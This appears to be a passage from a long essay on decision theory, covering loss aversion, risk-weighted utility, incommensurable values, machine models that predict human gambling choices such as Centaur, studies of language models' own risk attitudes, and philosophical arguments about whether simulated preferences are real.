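In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that expected-utility theorists cannot explain why people refuse small bets by assuming that an extra dollar is worth less to people who already have more. Suppose that Anna, however rich or poor she is, turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. If she maximises expected utility, gaining $110 would add less utility than losing $100 would take away. So the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least an eleventh with every $210 she gains. If she became $21,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less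 than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth to her now. Rabin calculated that she would have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, even a billion dollars.

Hardly anyone is like that. Prospect theory avoids the problem by applying the extra weight to losses at the reference point, wherever that is, so Anna can refuse the small bet and still accept the large one.

The size of loss aversion is less certain. Brown, Imai and colleagues' *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average factor of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) cites two other reviews with lower figures. A review of 17 studies of gambles put the factor at 1.31, and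 a review of 33 studies of how consumers choose brands put it at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model.

An average can also hide large differences between people. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, ran surveys with real payments on representative samples of the US population, 3,000 people in all. About half were loss tolerant, meaning that their factor was below 1. In one sample, 60 per cent accepted an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, a bet that loses a dollar on average, compared with 28 per cent of a group of students. Economists asked to predict the results were almost exactly right about the students but expected the public to behave the same way.

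The public treated gambles differently when they could lose money. They did not simply enjoy gambling, since only 39 per cent preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90, although the gamble pays $7.50 on average. Chapman and colleagues suggest that earlier research found so much loss aversion mainly because it relied on students, though some of its methods may also have inflated the figures. One large survey offered people 56 gambles, none of which lost money on average, so it could hardly have detected someone who likes bets that do. The results change the typical size of the factor, and for many people its direction, but not the formula.

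### Unknown odds

All these gambles have known probabilities, and people depart from expected utility in another way when the odds are unknown. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red balls and 50 green ones, and the other with 100 red and green balls in an unknown mixture. When drawing a red ball wins a prize, most people would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture. They also prefer that urn when green wins. If they were maximising expected utility, the first preference would mean that they put the chance of red in the unknown urn below 50 per cent, and the second would mean the same for green. Both chances can't be below 50 per cent, because one of the two colours has to come up. The 1992 version of prospect theory can handle this because its weights for uncertain events need not add up to 1, so a person could give red and green in the unknown urn a weight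 of 0.4 each. Tversky and Kahneman also mention that people often prefer a bet on a subject they know well to a bet on a matched chance event with clear odds, so people don't simply avoid vague odds.

### Can it be rational to weight risk?

Defenders of expected utility can accept all of this evidence and say that the formula describes how a rational agent would choose, and that humans fall short of it. But the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person can care about how an option's good and bad outcomes are spread across the possibilities, as well as about their average.

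Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements. For an option with two outcomes, where the better one has probability p, the formula is

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

The function r represents the chooser's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a chance of improvement counts for less than its probability, and the chooser is cautious. For the delivery robot's fast route, squaring gives −30 + 0.81 × 40, or 2.4. The slow route gives a certain 5, so the robot takes it. The robot would take the fast route only if the chance of a collision fell below about 6.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent under ordinary expected utility.

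The engineers could also have made the robot cautious by raising the penalty for a collision, which would make a collision count as worse. On Buchak's theory, a collision is exactly as bad as before, but the robot gives more weight to what happens if things go wrong.

Squaring also produces Allais's choices. Let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. With more than two outcomes, each increase in utility is multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. The gamble with a 1 per cent chance of nothing scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1, or about 0.990, so the chooser prefers the certain $1 million, which scores 1. In the other pair, the $5 million gamble scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.020 and the $1 million gamble scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.012, so the chooser prefers the $5 million gamble.

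Squaring the probabilities doesn't produce the choices from 1979, because a drop from certainty to 80 per cent then reduces a prize's value by the same proportion as a drop from 25 to 20 per cent. Producing those choices would take a function shaped like w in prospect theory. For gains, prospect theory and Buchak's theory have the same mathematical form, but Kahneman and Tversky wanted to describe how people choose, while Buchak wants to say how they may rationally choose.

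Her critics think that only expected-utility maximisers are rational. One of their arguments, which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls attractive, is that people who violate the axioms make plainly bad choices in decisions with several stages. Suppose Anna plays the game with the final round and has the majority's preferences from 1979. At the start she prefers to plan on gambling for the 4,000, so she pays a small fee to commit herself to it. If she reaches the final round, she prefers the certain 3,000 and pays another fee to be released. She has then paid two fees for something she could have had for free.

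But Anna could foresee this. If she knows that she will want the certain 3,000 in the final round, she can refuse to pay the second fee, or refuse to pay the first because she doesn't trust herself to stick to the plan. The argument shows that her preferences can be expensive or awkward to act on. Whether this makes them irrational depends on how much a rational person's preferences may change as she learns the outcome of each risk.

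In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak rejects arguments from two other critics, Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs. Pettigrew argues that expected utility can capture her choosers' preferences. One way to try this is to describe the outcomes in more detail, so that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than simply winning nothing. That may fairly describe some people's regret, but a theorist who can add details after seeing the choices can make almost anything fit, as with Thoma's coffee and tea. Briggs objects that Buchak's choosers lose a valuable way of simplifying their decisions. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, addresses further objections, including ones about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss.

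The cost-benefit account doesn't depend much on who wins this debate. Both sides think a rational person's preferences follow from the values and probabilities of the outcomes, but they disagree about how to combine the two.

### Betting a child's life

The philosopher John Searle thought the trouble went deeper than the choice of formula. In *The Classical Model of Rationality and its Weaknesses* (2002), he calls mathematical decision theory the most sophisticated form of a tradition that he traces to Aristotle and sees most clearly in Hume. He attacked the same tradition in *Rationality in Action* (2001), although, as Douglass notes in a review, he grants in the book's introduction that the classical model is a pretty good one.

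One of Searle's objections is that no odds would make him bet his child's life for a trifle. In the course notes *Searle, Chapter One, The Classical Model & Its Weaknesses*, the trifle is a Canadian one-dollar coin. Expected utility theory rules out this refusal. Suppose a parent values the dollar at 1 point and the child's death at minus a trillion. Under the theory, the parent should take the bet once the chance of death falls below about one in a trillion. If the death were a thousand times worse, the acceptable chance would be a thousand times smaller, but still above zero. Searle therefore rejects the theory's continuity axiom.

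Decision theorists often reply that people take such risks all the time. In *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) cite crossing a busy street to hunt for a bargain and driving without a safety belt. Parents also drive their children across town to save a few dollars on shoes, and every drive carries some chance of a fatal crash. If Searle did this too, he was already accepting a tiny risk to a child's life for a small gain.

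The reply shows that few people consistently refuse such risks, but as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out, the question is whether refusing them is unreasonable. They consider the objection that someone who always refuses will miss out on a great deal over a lifetime to avoid a total risk that may still be very small. A possible answer is that refusing can be reasonable on a single occasion even if always refusing would be foolish.

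Searle faces a harder problem when the outcomes get worse in small steps. Suppose a list starts with "a dollar and no harm to the child", followed by "no dollar and no harm", a scratch, a bruise, a sprained ankle and many worse harms, ending with the child's death. Each item is only slightly worse than the one before. It seems reasonable to risk a scratch for a good enough chance of the dollar, and to risk a bruise for a good enough chance of avoiding a scratch. In general, each item on the list is exactly as good as some gamble between its two neighbours.

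Now "no dollar and no harm" is as good as a gamble between the dollar and a scratch. The scratch is as good as a gamble between no harm and a bruise, so the parent can replace the scratch with that gamble, then replace the bruise in the same way, and so on down the list. "No dollar and no harm" is therefore exactly as good as a complicated gamble that can win a dollar at best and may kill the child. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that this follows whenever the parent trades off neighbouring items on the list, may swap equally good things within a gamble, and treats "equally good" as transitive.

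Searle would have to reject one of these assumptions. The swapping rule is controversial, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also doubt the small trade-offs, because a series of steps that each look harmless resembles the ancient puzzle of removing a heap of sand grain by grain. Another option is to say that somewhere on the list the harms become serious enough to take absolute priority over money. But a parent who applies this priority to every gain, not only to trifles, faces a further difficulty. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that any theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features: it recommends risking huge gains at terrible odds for something even bigger, it recommends giving up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or it allows cases where A is better than B and B is better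 than C but A is not better than C. A parent who refused every increase in risk would be giving up great gains as in the second case, perhaps including some for the child.

None of these options is hard to program. The engineers could have the robot compare routes first by the chance of hitting a pedestrian and use the points only to break ties. It would then never leave the depot, since every trip carries some risk and staying put carries none. If they told it to ignore chances below one in a billion, it would make deliveries again. Most people seem to ignore small risks in a similar way when they cross the road.

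### Values without a common scale

Searle may refuse the bet less because of the odds than because accepting it would treat the child's life as a stake. Driving a child to the shoe shop also involves risk, but the driver takes that risk in the course of looking after the child. Psychologists call exchanges like the bet taboo trade-offs. In a study from 2000, Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could either spend $1 million to save a boy's life or use the money for the hospital's other needs. People condemned him for choosing the money. Even when he saved the boy, they thought worse of him if he had deliberated long.

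The study is about how people judge others, so it doesn't show that they never make such comparisons themselves. Hospitals have to make them whenever they set a budget. But the study does suggest that people regard even making some calculations as a betrayal. A programmer could prevent a machine from scoring certain options against each other. Its behaviour would then conform to the taboo, but a critic could fairly doubt that it cared about the boy.

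The philosopher Ruth Chang has questioned the common scale without relying on taboos. The citizen in *Making Decisions* could not say whether the country house or the city apartment was better. If the two homes had been equally good, taking $100 off the price of the house would have made it the better choice. But for most people, such a discount would not settle the matter. So the homes were not equally good, though neither was better. Chang says that they are on a par, which is a fourth way for two things to compare besides better, worse and equal. Others say that they are incomparable.

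Either way, no single utility function can represent the citizen's preferences, because it would rank any two options as equal or one above the other, and he does not. It would be hard to call him irrational for this alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require complete preferences, since it constrains the judgments people have without requiring them to judge every pair of options.

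A program can also compare options without giving each one a single overall score. Suppose the house scores 8 for space and 5 for convenience, and the apartment scores 6 and 7. The program's weight for space is specified only as somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent, with the rest going to convenience, and it prefers an option only if that option wins at every weight in this range. At 60 per cent, the house wins by 6.8 to 6.4. At 40 per cent, the apartment wins by 6.6 to 6.2. The program therefore has no preference, and it still has none after the discount adds 0.1 to the house's score.

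The program still has to choose, even though the calculation doesn't settle which option to take. The programmer can have it toss a coin or take the first home on the list. Chang thinks that people can do better. When a person's reasons don't settle the choice, she can commit herself to one option and so give herself a reason to choose it that she didn't have before. If Chang is right, a complete account of choice needs something besides the scoring of options, though a machine might be able to have it too.

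### What the failures count against

Expected utility has clearly failed as a description of how people choose, but its rivals are formulas as well. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, show how similar they are from a programmer's point of view. In a model that allows for some randomness in people's choices, the probability that a person takes a gamble is proportional to

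exp(Σ pᵢ × u(xᵢ))

if the person follows expected utility, where pᵢ is the probability of the outcome xᵢ and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. For prospect theory it is proportional to

exp(Σ π(pᵢ) × u(xᵢ))

where π turns probabilities into decision weights. (This is the simpler, original way of weighting them.) The programmer replaces one term. Ho and Griffiths also describe an approach called resource rationality, which treats human departures from expected utility as what a maximiser would do if its time and computing power were limited. On that view the errors would themselves be signs of calculation.

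The experiments are therefore evidence against one formula, but not against computation. Any experiment consists of a finite number of choices, and a program can reproduce them by looking up each answer in a table. So no set of choices, however strange, could show that the chooser was doing something a computer cannot do.

This makes the defence hard to refute but rather weak, because the cost-benefit account is about how people choose and not only about which choices they make. Kahneman and Tversky's chooser and Buchak's both put a value on each option and take the best. The robot that puts pedestrians first comes close, though it needs two numbers for each route instead of one. The program with no preference between the homes fits the account only until its scores no longer settle the choice, and the lookup table does not fit it at all.

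Framing challenges the account more than Allais's gambles do. In a 1981 experiment, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group read that one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another group read the same programmes described by the number of deaths, with 400 people dying under the certain option, and 78 per cent chose the gamble.

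Prospect theory explains the change by a shift in the reference point. People treat the 200 survivors as a gain and choose the certain option, but they treat the 400 deaths as a loss and gamble. The options are the same in both versions, so if people were maximising something, it depended on how the options were described. The theory takes that description, or frame, as given. Tversky and Kahneman divided choice into framing the problem and evaluating the options, and in 1992 they wrote that no formal theory of framing was available. A program could use their formulas to evaluate a gain of 200 lives, but not to decide whether to treat the outcome as 200 people saved or 400 people lost.

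## Machines that reproduce human choices

A lookup table can reproduce any recorded choices, but it cannot predict how people will choose between a new pair of gambles. To find out how well a program captures human choice, researchers therefore test it on choices that were not used to build it.

### Prediction competitions

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes an open competition of this kind. Teams received people's choices in 210 pairs of gambles and had to predict how often people would pick each option in 60 further pairs. The pairs included versions of Allais's and Ellsberg's problems. People chose from each pair 25 times, and after the first five choices they also learned what the rejected gamble would have paid.

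Only one of the 20 competing programs used no psychological theory, and it came sixteenth. The winner combined machine learning with a psychological model called BEAST. In BEAST, a chooser estimates the expected value of each gamble and then adjusts the estimate by imagining some outcomes. The chooser may assume the worst, treat all outcomes as equally likely, notice only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, or try to avoid immediate regret. The winning program took BEAST's predictions and the ideas behind them as inputs, and learned from the data how to combine the two.

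The organisers scored each program by how many people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the program did. The winner scored about 24, and the program without any theory scored 15. A program based heavily on BEAST, with no machine learning, came second with 23, a difference that could be due to luck. In a separate comparison on gambles without feedback, BEAST scored 15 and prospect theory 7, although the researchers had fitted BEAST to more data. Evidently a formula can account for the famous anomalies and still be mediocre at predicting what people do with an ordinary gamble.

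Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, blamed the poor results of pure machine learning on a shortage of data. To address this, they trained a neural network to imitate BEAST on tens of thousands of invented gambles, then adjusted it with the few human choices they had. They also collected a new dataset, now called choices13k, of over 240,000 human judgments on more than 13,000 problems.

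In a 2021 paper in *Science*, Joshua Peterson and colleagues used these data to look for a better theory. They trained neural networks under different restrictions. One network could learn any utility function but had to combine utilities with probabilities as expected utility theory does. Another could also learn decision weights, as in prospect theory. Networks that had to value each gamble separately predicted choices less well than networks that could consider both gambles together. A simpler model did nearly as well by mixing two value functions and two weighting functions in proportions that depended on the pair of gambles.

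If this is right, the value people give a gamble can depend on what they are comparing it with. A delivery robot that chose this way might score the fast route differently depending on whether the alternative was the slow route or staying at the depot. This is a problem for the simplest version of the cost-benefit account, in which a chooser values each option separately before comparing them.

### A model that learned only arithmetic

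A language model is a network trained to produce text, which can consist entirely of arithmetic. In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a small language model, Arithmetic-GPT, on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50, the kind needed to calculate the expected value of a gamble. The equations contained no human choices, but the probabilities and amounts in them occurred about as often as they do in everyday life, so small amounts of money were far more common than large ones.

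Arithmetic-GPT completes equations and does not choose anything. Zhu and colleagues gave it the sums for each pair of gambles in choices13k and recorded the numbers that its last layer produced. They then fitted a statistical formula that turned those numbers into the share of people who chose each gamble. They left out choices that people had made after feedback. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each method accounts for:

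| Method | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT before any training | 21.0% |
| Expected value | 31.6% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, trained on equations with spoiled answers | 61.4% |
| Arithmetic-GPT | 70.8% |
| Neural network trained directly on the human choices | 82.7% |

Arithmetic-GPT beat prospect theory by 19 percentage points, but part of that lead came from the formula added on top of the model to predict choices. The formula used 960 numbers for each pair of gambles, while prospect theory has only a few adjustable parameters. Zhu and colleagues corrected for this difference, but even an untrained network explained a fifth of the variation. The version trained without reliable answers also beat prospect theory, so the fit does not depend entirely on the model learning to calculate expected values.

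The trained model's internal scale for probabilities curved much like the decision weights in prospect theory, and its scale for money was steeper for losses than for gains. It had learned both from equations alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people's departures from expected value might mostly come from errors in calculating it. Defenders of the cost-benefit account could welcome this, because it would mean that people in the experiments on risk were calculating, though imprecisely.

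A psychologist might doubt that errors fully explain these choices, and there is evidence for that doubt. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that many people stood by Allais's choices after reading an argument against them, though people don't usually defend a mistake in arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues themselves say that language models do not directly model human thought processes, and no person learns about gambles from a million random equations.

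### Centaur

In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented a much more ambitious model, Centaur, in *Nature*. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had trained on a vast amount of text, and trained it further on the results of 160 psychological experiments. These contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, in tasks that ranged from gambling to memory. The researchers rewrote each experiment by hand as text. Each text covered one participant's whole session, and Centaur learned to predict that person's next response from everything before it. If Anna had taken the sure amount in nine gambles, for example, Centaur could use those choices to predict that she would take it again in the tenth.

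Centaur did better than specialised models, which psychologists had written for individual tasks, at predicting the choices of people who were not in its training data. The network's internal activity also matched brain scans more closely after the extra training.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They point out that a theory of the mind rules some things out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember an event better the longer ago it happened, or to recall long lists of words more easily than short ones. Centaur could learn to predict such people as readily as real ones, provided their behaviour followed some regular pattern. We can therefore learn little from its success about how human memory works.

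The utility function for the broken robot could also fit any behaviour, but it made no predictions. Centaur predicts new people's choices very well, so it has picked up real regularities in human behaviour. Orr and colleagues are right that this does not establish the mechanism.

Some of Orr and colleagues' other points are weaker. They calculate that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data, which makes a good fit look easy to achieve. But Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues explain in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) that the extra training adjusted only a small set of added parameters and left Llama's own unchanged. Orr and colleagues also object that nobody has given human participants the text versions that Centaur reads. Reading a description is hardly the same as doing the task when people must press a key quickly for one picture and hold back for another.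 The objection matters less for gambles, which people normally read about anyway.

Da Pelo and colleagues tested whether Centaur's results depend on features unique to Centaur. They used the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to a particular second choice, and people have to learn which choices tend to lead to rewards. Other language models, given a description of the task's structure but no training on it, predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur in some comparisons. Models without Centaur's extra training could also match brain scans closely. Da Pelo and colleagues compare this to an aeroplane, which flies without working like a bird. If several quite different systems produce the same results, those results cannot establish that any one of them works as a person does.

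Binz and colleagues have moved some way towards their critics. According to Orr and colleagues, they described Centaur in a 2024 preprint as the first true unified model of human cognition, but dropped that claim from the version in *Nature*. There they present a model that predicts behaviour in any domain as a step towards a theory. In their example of how such a step might work, another language model proposed an explanation of how people choose between two products. The researchers then used Centaur to find predictable choices that the explanation had missed, which allowed them to improve it. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that a model without a mechanism is useless to science, though it implies that the mechanism has to come from somewhere else.

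### Language models choosing for themselves

Centaur predicts what a person will choose. Several groups have instead offered gambles to ordinary language models and asked what the models themselves would choose. One group used an eighteenth-century puzzle.

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance halves with each toss while the prize doubles, so every possible toss adds $1 to the expected value:

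½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum is infinite, and anyone who maximised expected money would pay any price to play. People typically offer only a small amount.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected value. With some randomness in the answers, 26 named a finite sum, and the median was $10, which looks like a human response. When the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, giving it an expected value of $21, 26 of the models bid in line with that figure. The typical model roughly doubled its bid, even though shortening the game only removes chances of larger prizes and so gives neither a cautious person nor a maximiser a reason to offer more. It seems to have calculated the expected value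 when that was finite and given a sensible-looking number when it was not.

Other changes to the game had similar effects. When the models had $10,000 and could play 100 times, about half of them offered exactly $100 a round, the most they could afford. Asking them to imagine being human made their answers more human-like in some cases, but 65 per cent of the patterns stayed the same. Huang and colleagues compared the models with human behaviour reported in earlier research and did not put the same questions to people. They also switched off the reasoning mode of most models that had one.

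Whether a model reasons step by step before answering appears to greatly affect its choices. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. Reasoning models chose almost as an expected-value maximiser would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models, the correlation was below 0.5. Their choices depended heavily on which gamble came first and on whether the question described gains or losses, and this framing affected them more than it affected people. Comparisons between pairs of open models that differed mainly in their training suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the cause.

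None of the well-known commercial models closely resembled the people. The best match, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42. The people's choices barely correlated with expected value, but Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people were likely to depart from it, so the results overstate how far people do so in general.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, found that the choices of OpenAI's models had moved closer to expected value over time. They offered each model a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens or a sure amount, and varied the sure amount to find the point at which the model valued the two equally. This was 7.6 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. The sure amounts rose in whole tokens, so a perfect maximiser would also score 9.5. The newer models' answers also changed less when the question was reworded. Mikaelson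 and colleagues think both changes occurred because newer models more often calculate the expected value, which does not depend on the wording. They note that older models also came closer to expected value when they could reason aloud or see all the options side by side, which makes the calculation easier.

The reasoning models therefore fit the cost-benefit account better than people do. They produce an estimate for each option and pick the larger one. But it would be strange to conclude that they want the tokens more clearly than a person wants money, since the tokens had no use and most of the models behaved as if they were doing arithmetic.

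### Conflicting results

The move towards calculation is not universal. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other leading models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested, and its answers varied most when the wording changed. (They call it the most stable of the group, but their figures show the opposite.) Claude valued the same gamble at 9.1 tokens when choosing for itself and 8.0 when choosing for a human. GPT-5.6 made no such distinction, but it became more cautious as the stakes rose, giving up about 8 per cent of the expected value at $10 million.

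Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) report the opposite trend in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They put classic survey questions to twelve older models. On six questions about preferences, the more advanced models answered more like humans. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer once, the small Claude 3 Haiku three times and the larger Claude 3 Opus four times. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, the more advanced models were more often correct.

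The studies tested different models on different tasks:

| Study | Models | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Bini and colleagues | 12, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro | Classic survey questions |
| Ge and colleagues | 20, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three pairs of gambles in many versions |
| Huang and colleagues | 28, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | St Petersburg game |
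| Mikaelson and colleagues | Nine, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, plus older OpenAI models | Even chances against sure amounts |

Most of the models Bini and colleagues studied came before the wave of training in mathematical reasoning. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the larger models more human-like, and reasoning training may then have reversed the trend. The tasks also differ. Many of the classic questions involve certainty or small probabilities, where people depart furthest from expected utility, while Mikaelson and colleagues used only even chances. A model could appear to maximise expected utility on their test and still make Allais's choices.

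Researchers also disagree about whether a model carries the same risk attitude from one situation to another. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models and 100 people steer a drone, sort patients by urgency and invest money. In each task the model or person first rated how risky the situation was and then picked an action, so the researchers could separate seeing a danger from being willing to face it. Five of the models ranked in the same order from cautious to bold in all three tasks. The models' risk attitudes also fell within a narrower range than the people's.

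The sixth model, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With it included, the models' ranking in the drone task is no longer reliably related to their ranking in the others, and excluding it after seeing the results makes the agreement among the other five less impressive. A stable ranking is also compatible with what Mikaelson and colleagues found. If every model grows more cautious as the stakes rise, the ranking can stay the same even though each model's behaviour changes considerably.

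### Borrowed losses and reported feelings

When language models make choices like people's, they may be copying. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about an invented experiment and then offered them the same bets. In one version of the experiment, most participants had avoided losses, and in the other, most had accepted even bets. Qwen weighed losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains after reading the first version and 0.94 times after reading the second. For GPT-4o, the figures were about 1.24 and 1.07. The results were almost the same whether the invented experiment had 10,583 participants or 43.

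In another test, the models read a summary of a real scientific paper. GPT-4o weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after reading about Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, which reports strong loss aversion, and 1.04 times as heavily after reading about a paper that found hardly any. This test is weaker evidence because the prompt told the models to use only the information in the text. Both tests make it plausible that models also pick up loss aversion from their training data, but they do not show this, because they measure only the effect of text in the prompt.

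Critics who think choice involves feeling may be more interested in an experiment in Marks and Vollberg's *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026). They asked ten models to rate how it would feel to win or lose up to £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. In a 2016 study by Caroline Charpentier and colleagues, people's ratings of this kind predicted their gambling better than the sums of money did.

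Each extra pound changed the models' ratings less than the one before, as it does with human ratings. But most models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put large wins at the top of the scale and losses of the same size only halfway to the bottom. When Marks and Vollberg had two of the models rate many outcomes together, the ratings became almost proportional to the money.

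Little of this carried over to choices. The models showed no matching preference for gains when they chose between gambles, and most largely followed expected value. In the two models the researchers examined closely, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, the ratings did not reliably explain choices better than the amounts of money did. Marks and Vollberg do not take the ratings as evidence of feeling. The result suggests that these models can describe how a loss would feel without the description having much to do with what they choose, whereas a person who dreaded losing £10 would normally hesitate to bet it.

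### Predicting a preference and having one

Suppose Centaur receives records of two people's choices between a sure amount and a gamble. Anna has always taken the sure amount, and Tom has always gambled. Centaur predicts that each will choose the same way again. The same network with the same parameters makes both predictions. If these predictions revealed the network's own preferences, it would have to prefer the sure amount to the gamble and also the gamble to the sure amount.

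It is more natural to say that Centaur has information about what Anna and Tom prefer. A barman may know exactly what each of his regulars will order, but you couldn't tell from this what he drinks himself. He presumably has tastes of his own, but Centaur could make all its predictions without having any.

The distinction becomes less clear if engineers make the delivery robot do whatever Centaur predicts Anna would do. The robot takes the slow route to avoid collisions, and it would do so in new situations too. On the revealed preference view, it prefers the slow route. Someone who thinks of a preference as a state of mind will want to know what goes on inside the system.

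In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that judging whether a machine is intelligent requires looking at how it works inside. He imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and prints the next line. It could talk as sensibly as any person, but Block said that it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in the conversation belonged to its programmers.

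The same machine could talk about its plans and its longing for a holiday, and choose between gambles exactly as Anna would. If it wants nothing, behaving like someone who wants things is not enough to make something want them.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because its list would be too long. A conversation of 1,000 characters, drawn from 30 symbols, could run in about 10^1,477 ways. If just one in every 10^1,000 made sense, the list would still need about 10^477 entries, and the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, but its size affects what one can infer about real machines. Centaur handles people and gambles that are not in its data, so it cannot be working from a list alone. Good behaviour across many new situations is evidence of some internal organisation, though not necessarily the kind people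 have.

Functionalists can agree with Block. Da Pelo and colleagues call Centaur "functionalist by default", meaning that its makers judge it by whether its outputs match human choices. Functionalism in philosophy also requires the right interactions between mental states, and Block's machine has no separate states to interact. So a functionalist may share the critics' doubts about Centaur for much the same reason.

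### Simulated storms

John Searle thought that copying the brain's internal organisation in a program would not produce a mind. In 1980 he remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave everyone drenched. In the same way, he argued, a simulation of a mind may work out what a person would think or want without thinking or wanting anything. He held that brains produce minds through their biological powers, much as stomachs digest food, and that running a program does not supply those powers.

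Searle's rain example shows that a simulation need not be the real thing, but some simulations are. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator really adds the numbers, and a program that simulates a chess player really plays chess. Rain has to be made of water, but a sum can be worked out on paper or in silicon. Whether a simulated desire would be a desire depends on whether desires are more like rain or more like sums. Functionalists say they are more like sums.

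### Replacing neurons one at a time

In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that organisation is what counts, even for conscious experience. Suppose surgeons replace one of Anna's neurons with a silicon chip that responds to signals from its neighbours and sends signals on just as the neuron did. They go on until her whole brain is silicon. Because each chip does the same job as the neuron it replaced, Anna behaves as before throughout. She still asks for chocolate and says how much she is looking forward to it.

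If the silicon Anna has no experiences, she must have lost them as her neurons were replaced. If they vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron took her from a full mental life to none. They could also have faded gradually, but then at some stage she had only a faint trace of her craving while saying, and apparently believing, that it was as strong as ever. She would have been completely wrong about her own experience even though nothing had gone wrong in her thinking. Chalmers found both possibilities hard to believe and concluded that her experiences would stay the same.

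People are sometimes badly wrong about their experiences. Some patients who go blind after a stroke insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients have damaged brains and reason poorly about their condition, whereas every part of Anna's brain still does its job. Searle had already described another possibility in 1992, in which the patient's experience shrinks and she notices with horror that her mouth keeps saying that all is well. But her horrified thought would be new, and no change in the organisation of her brain would account for it. Critics can accept this consequence if they do not already hold that thoughts depend on organisation, so the argument challenges their view without refuting it.

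It also offers little support for present language models. The silicon Anna has a part for every neuron in her old brain, connected in the same way. Centaur learned to match people's answers, and nobody designed its internal connections to copy those in a brain.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects to the first step of the operation. Besides passing on signals, neurons use energy and release chemicals, and some may fire partly to clear away waste from their own metabolism. A chip that did everything such a neuron does would need a metabolism too, and silicon is a poor material for one. Perhaps only another neuron could replace a neuron. In that case the surgeons cannot begin, and we can conclude nothing about silicon from Chalmers's story.

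A functionalist can reply that the chip need not copy everything a neuron does, only its effects on the rest of the brain. If a neuron fires to clear waste, the chip could send the same signal at the same moment without producing any waste. Cochlear implants have no metabolism, yet people hear with them when they stand in for damaged cells in the inner ear. Seth would say that this reply takes for granted which of a neuron's activities matter to the mind, and he suspects that staying alive is one of them. Cochlear implants cannot settle that, because they send signals to a living brain.

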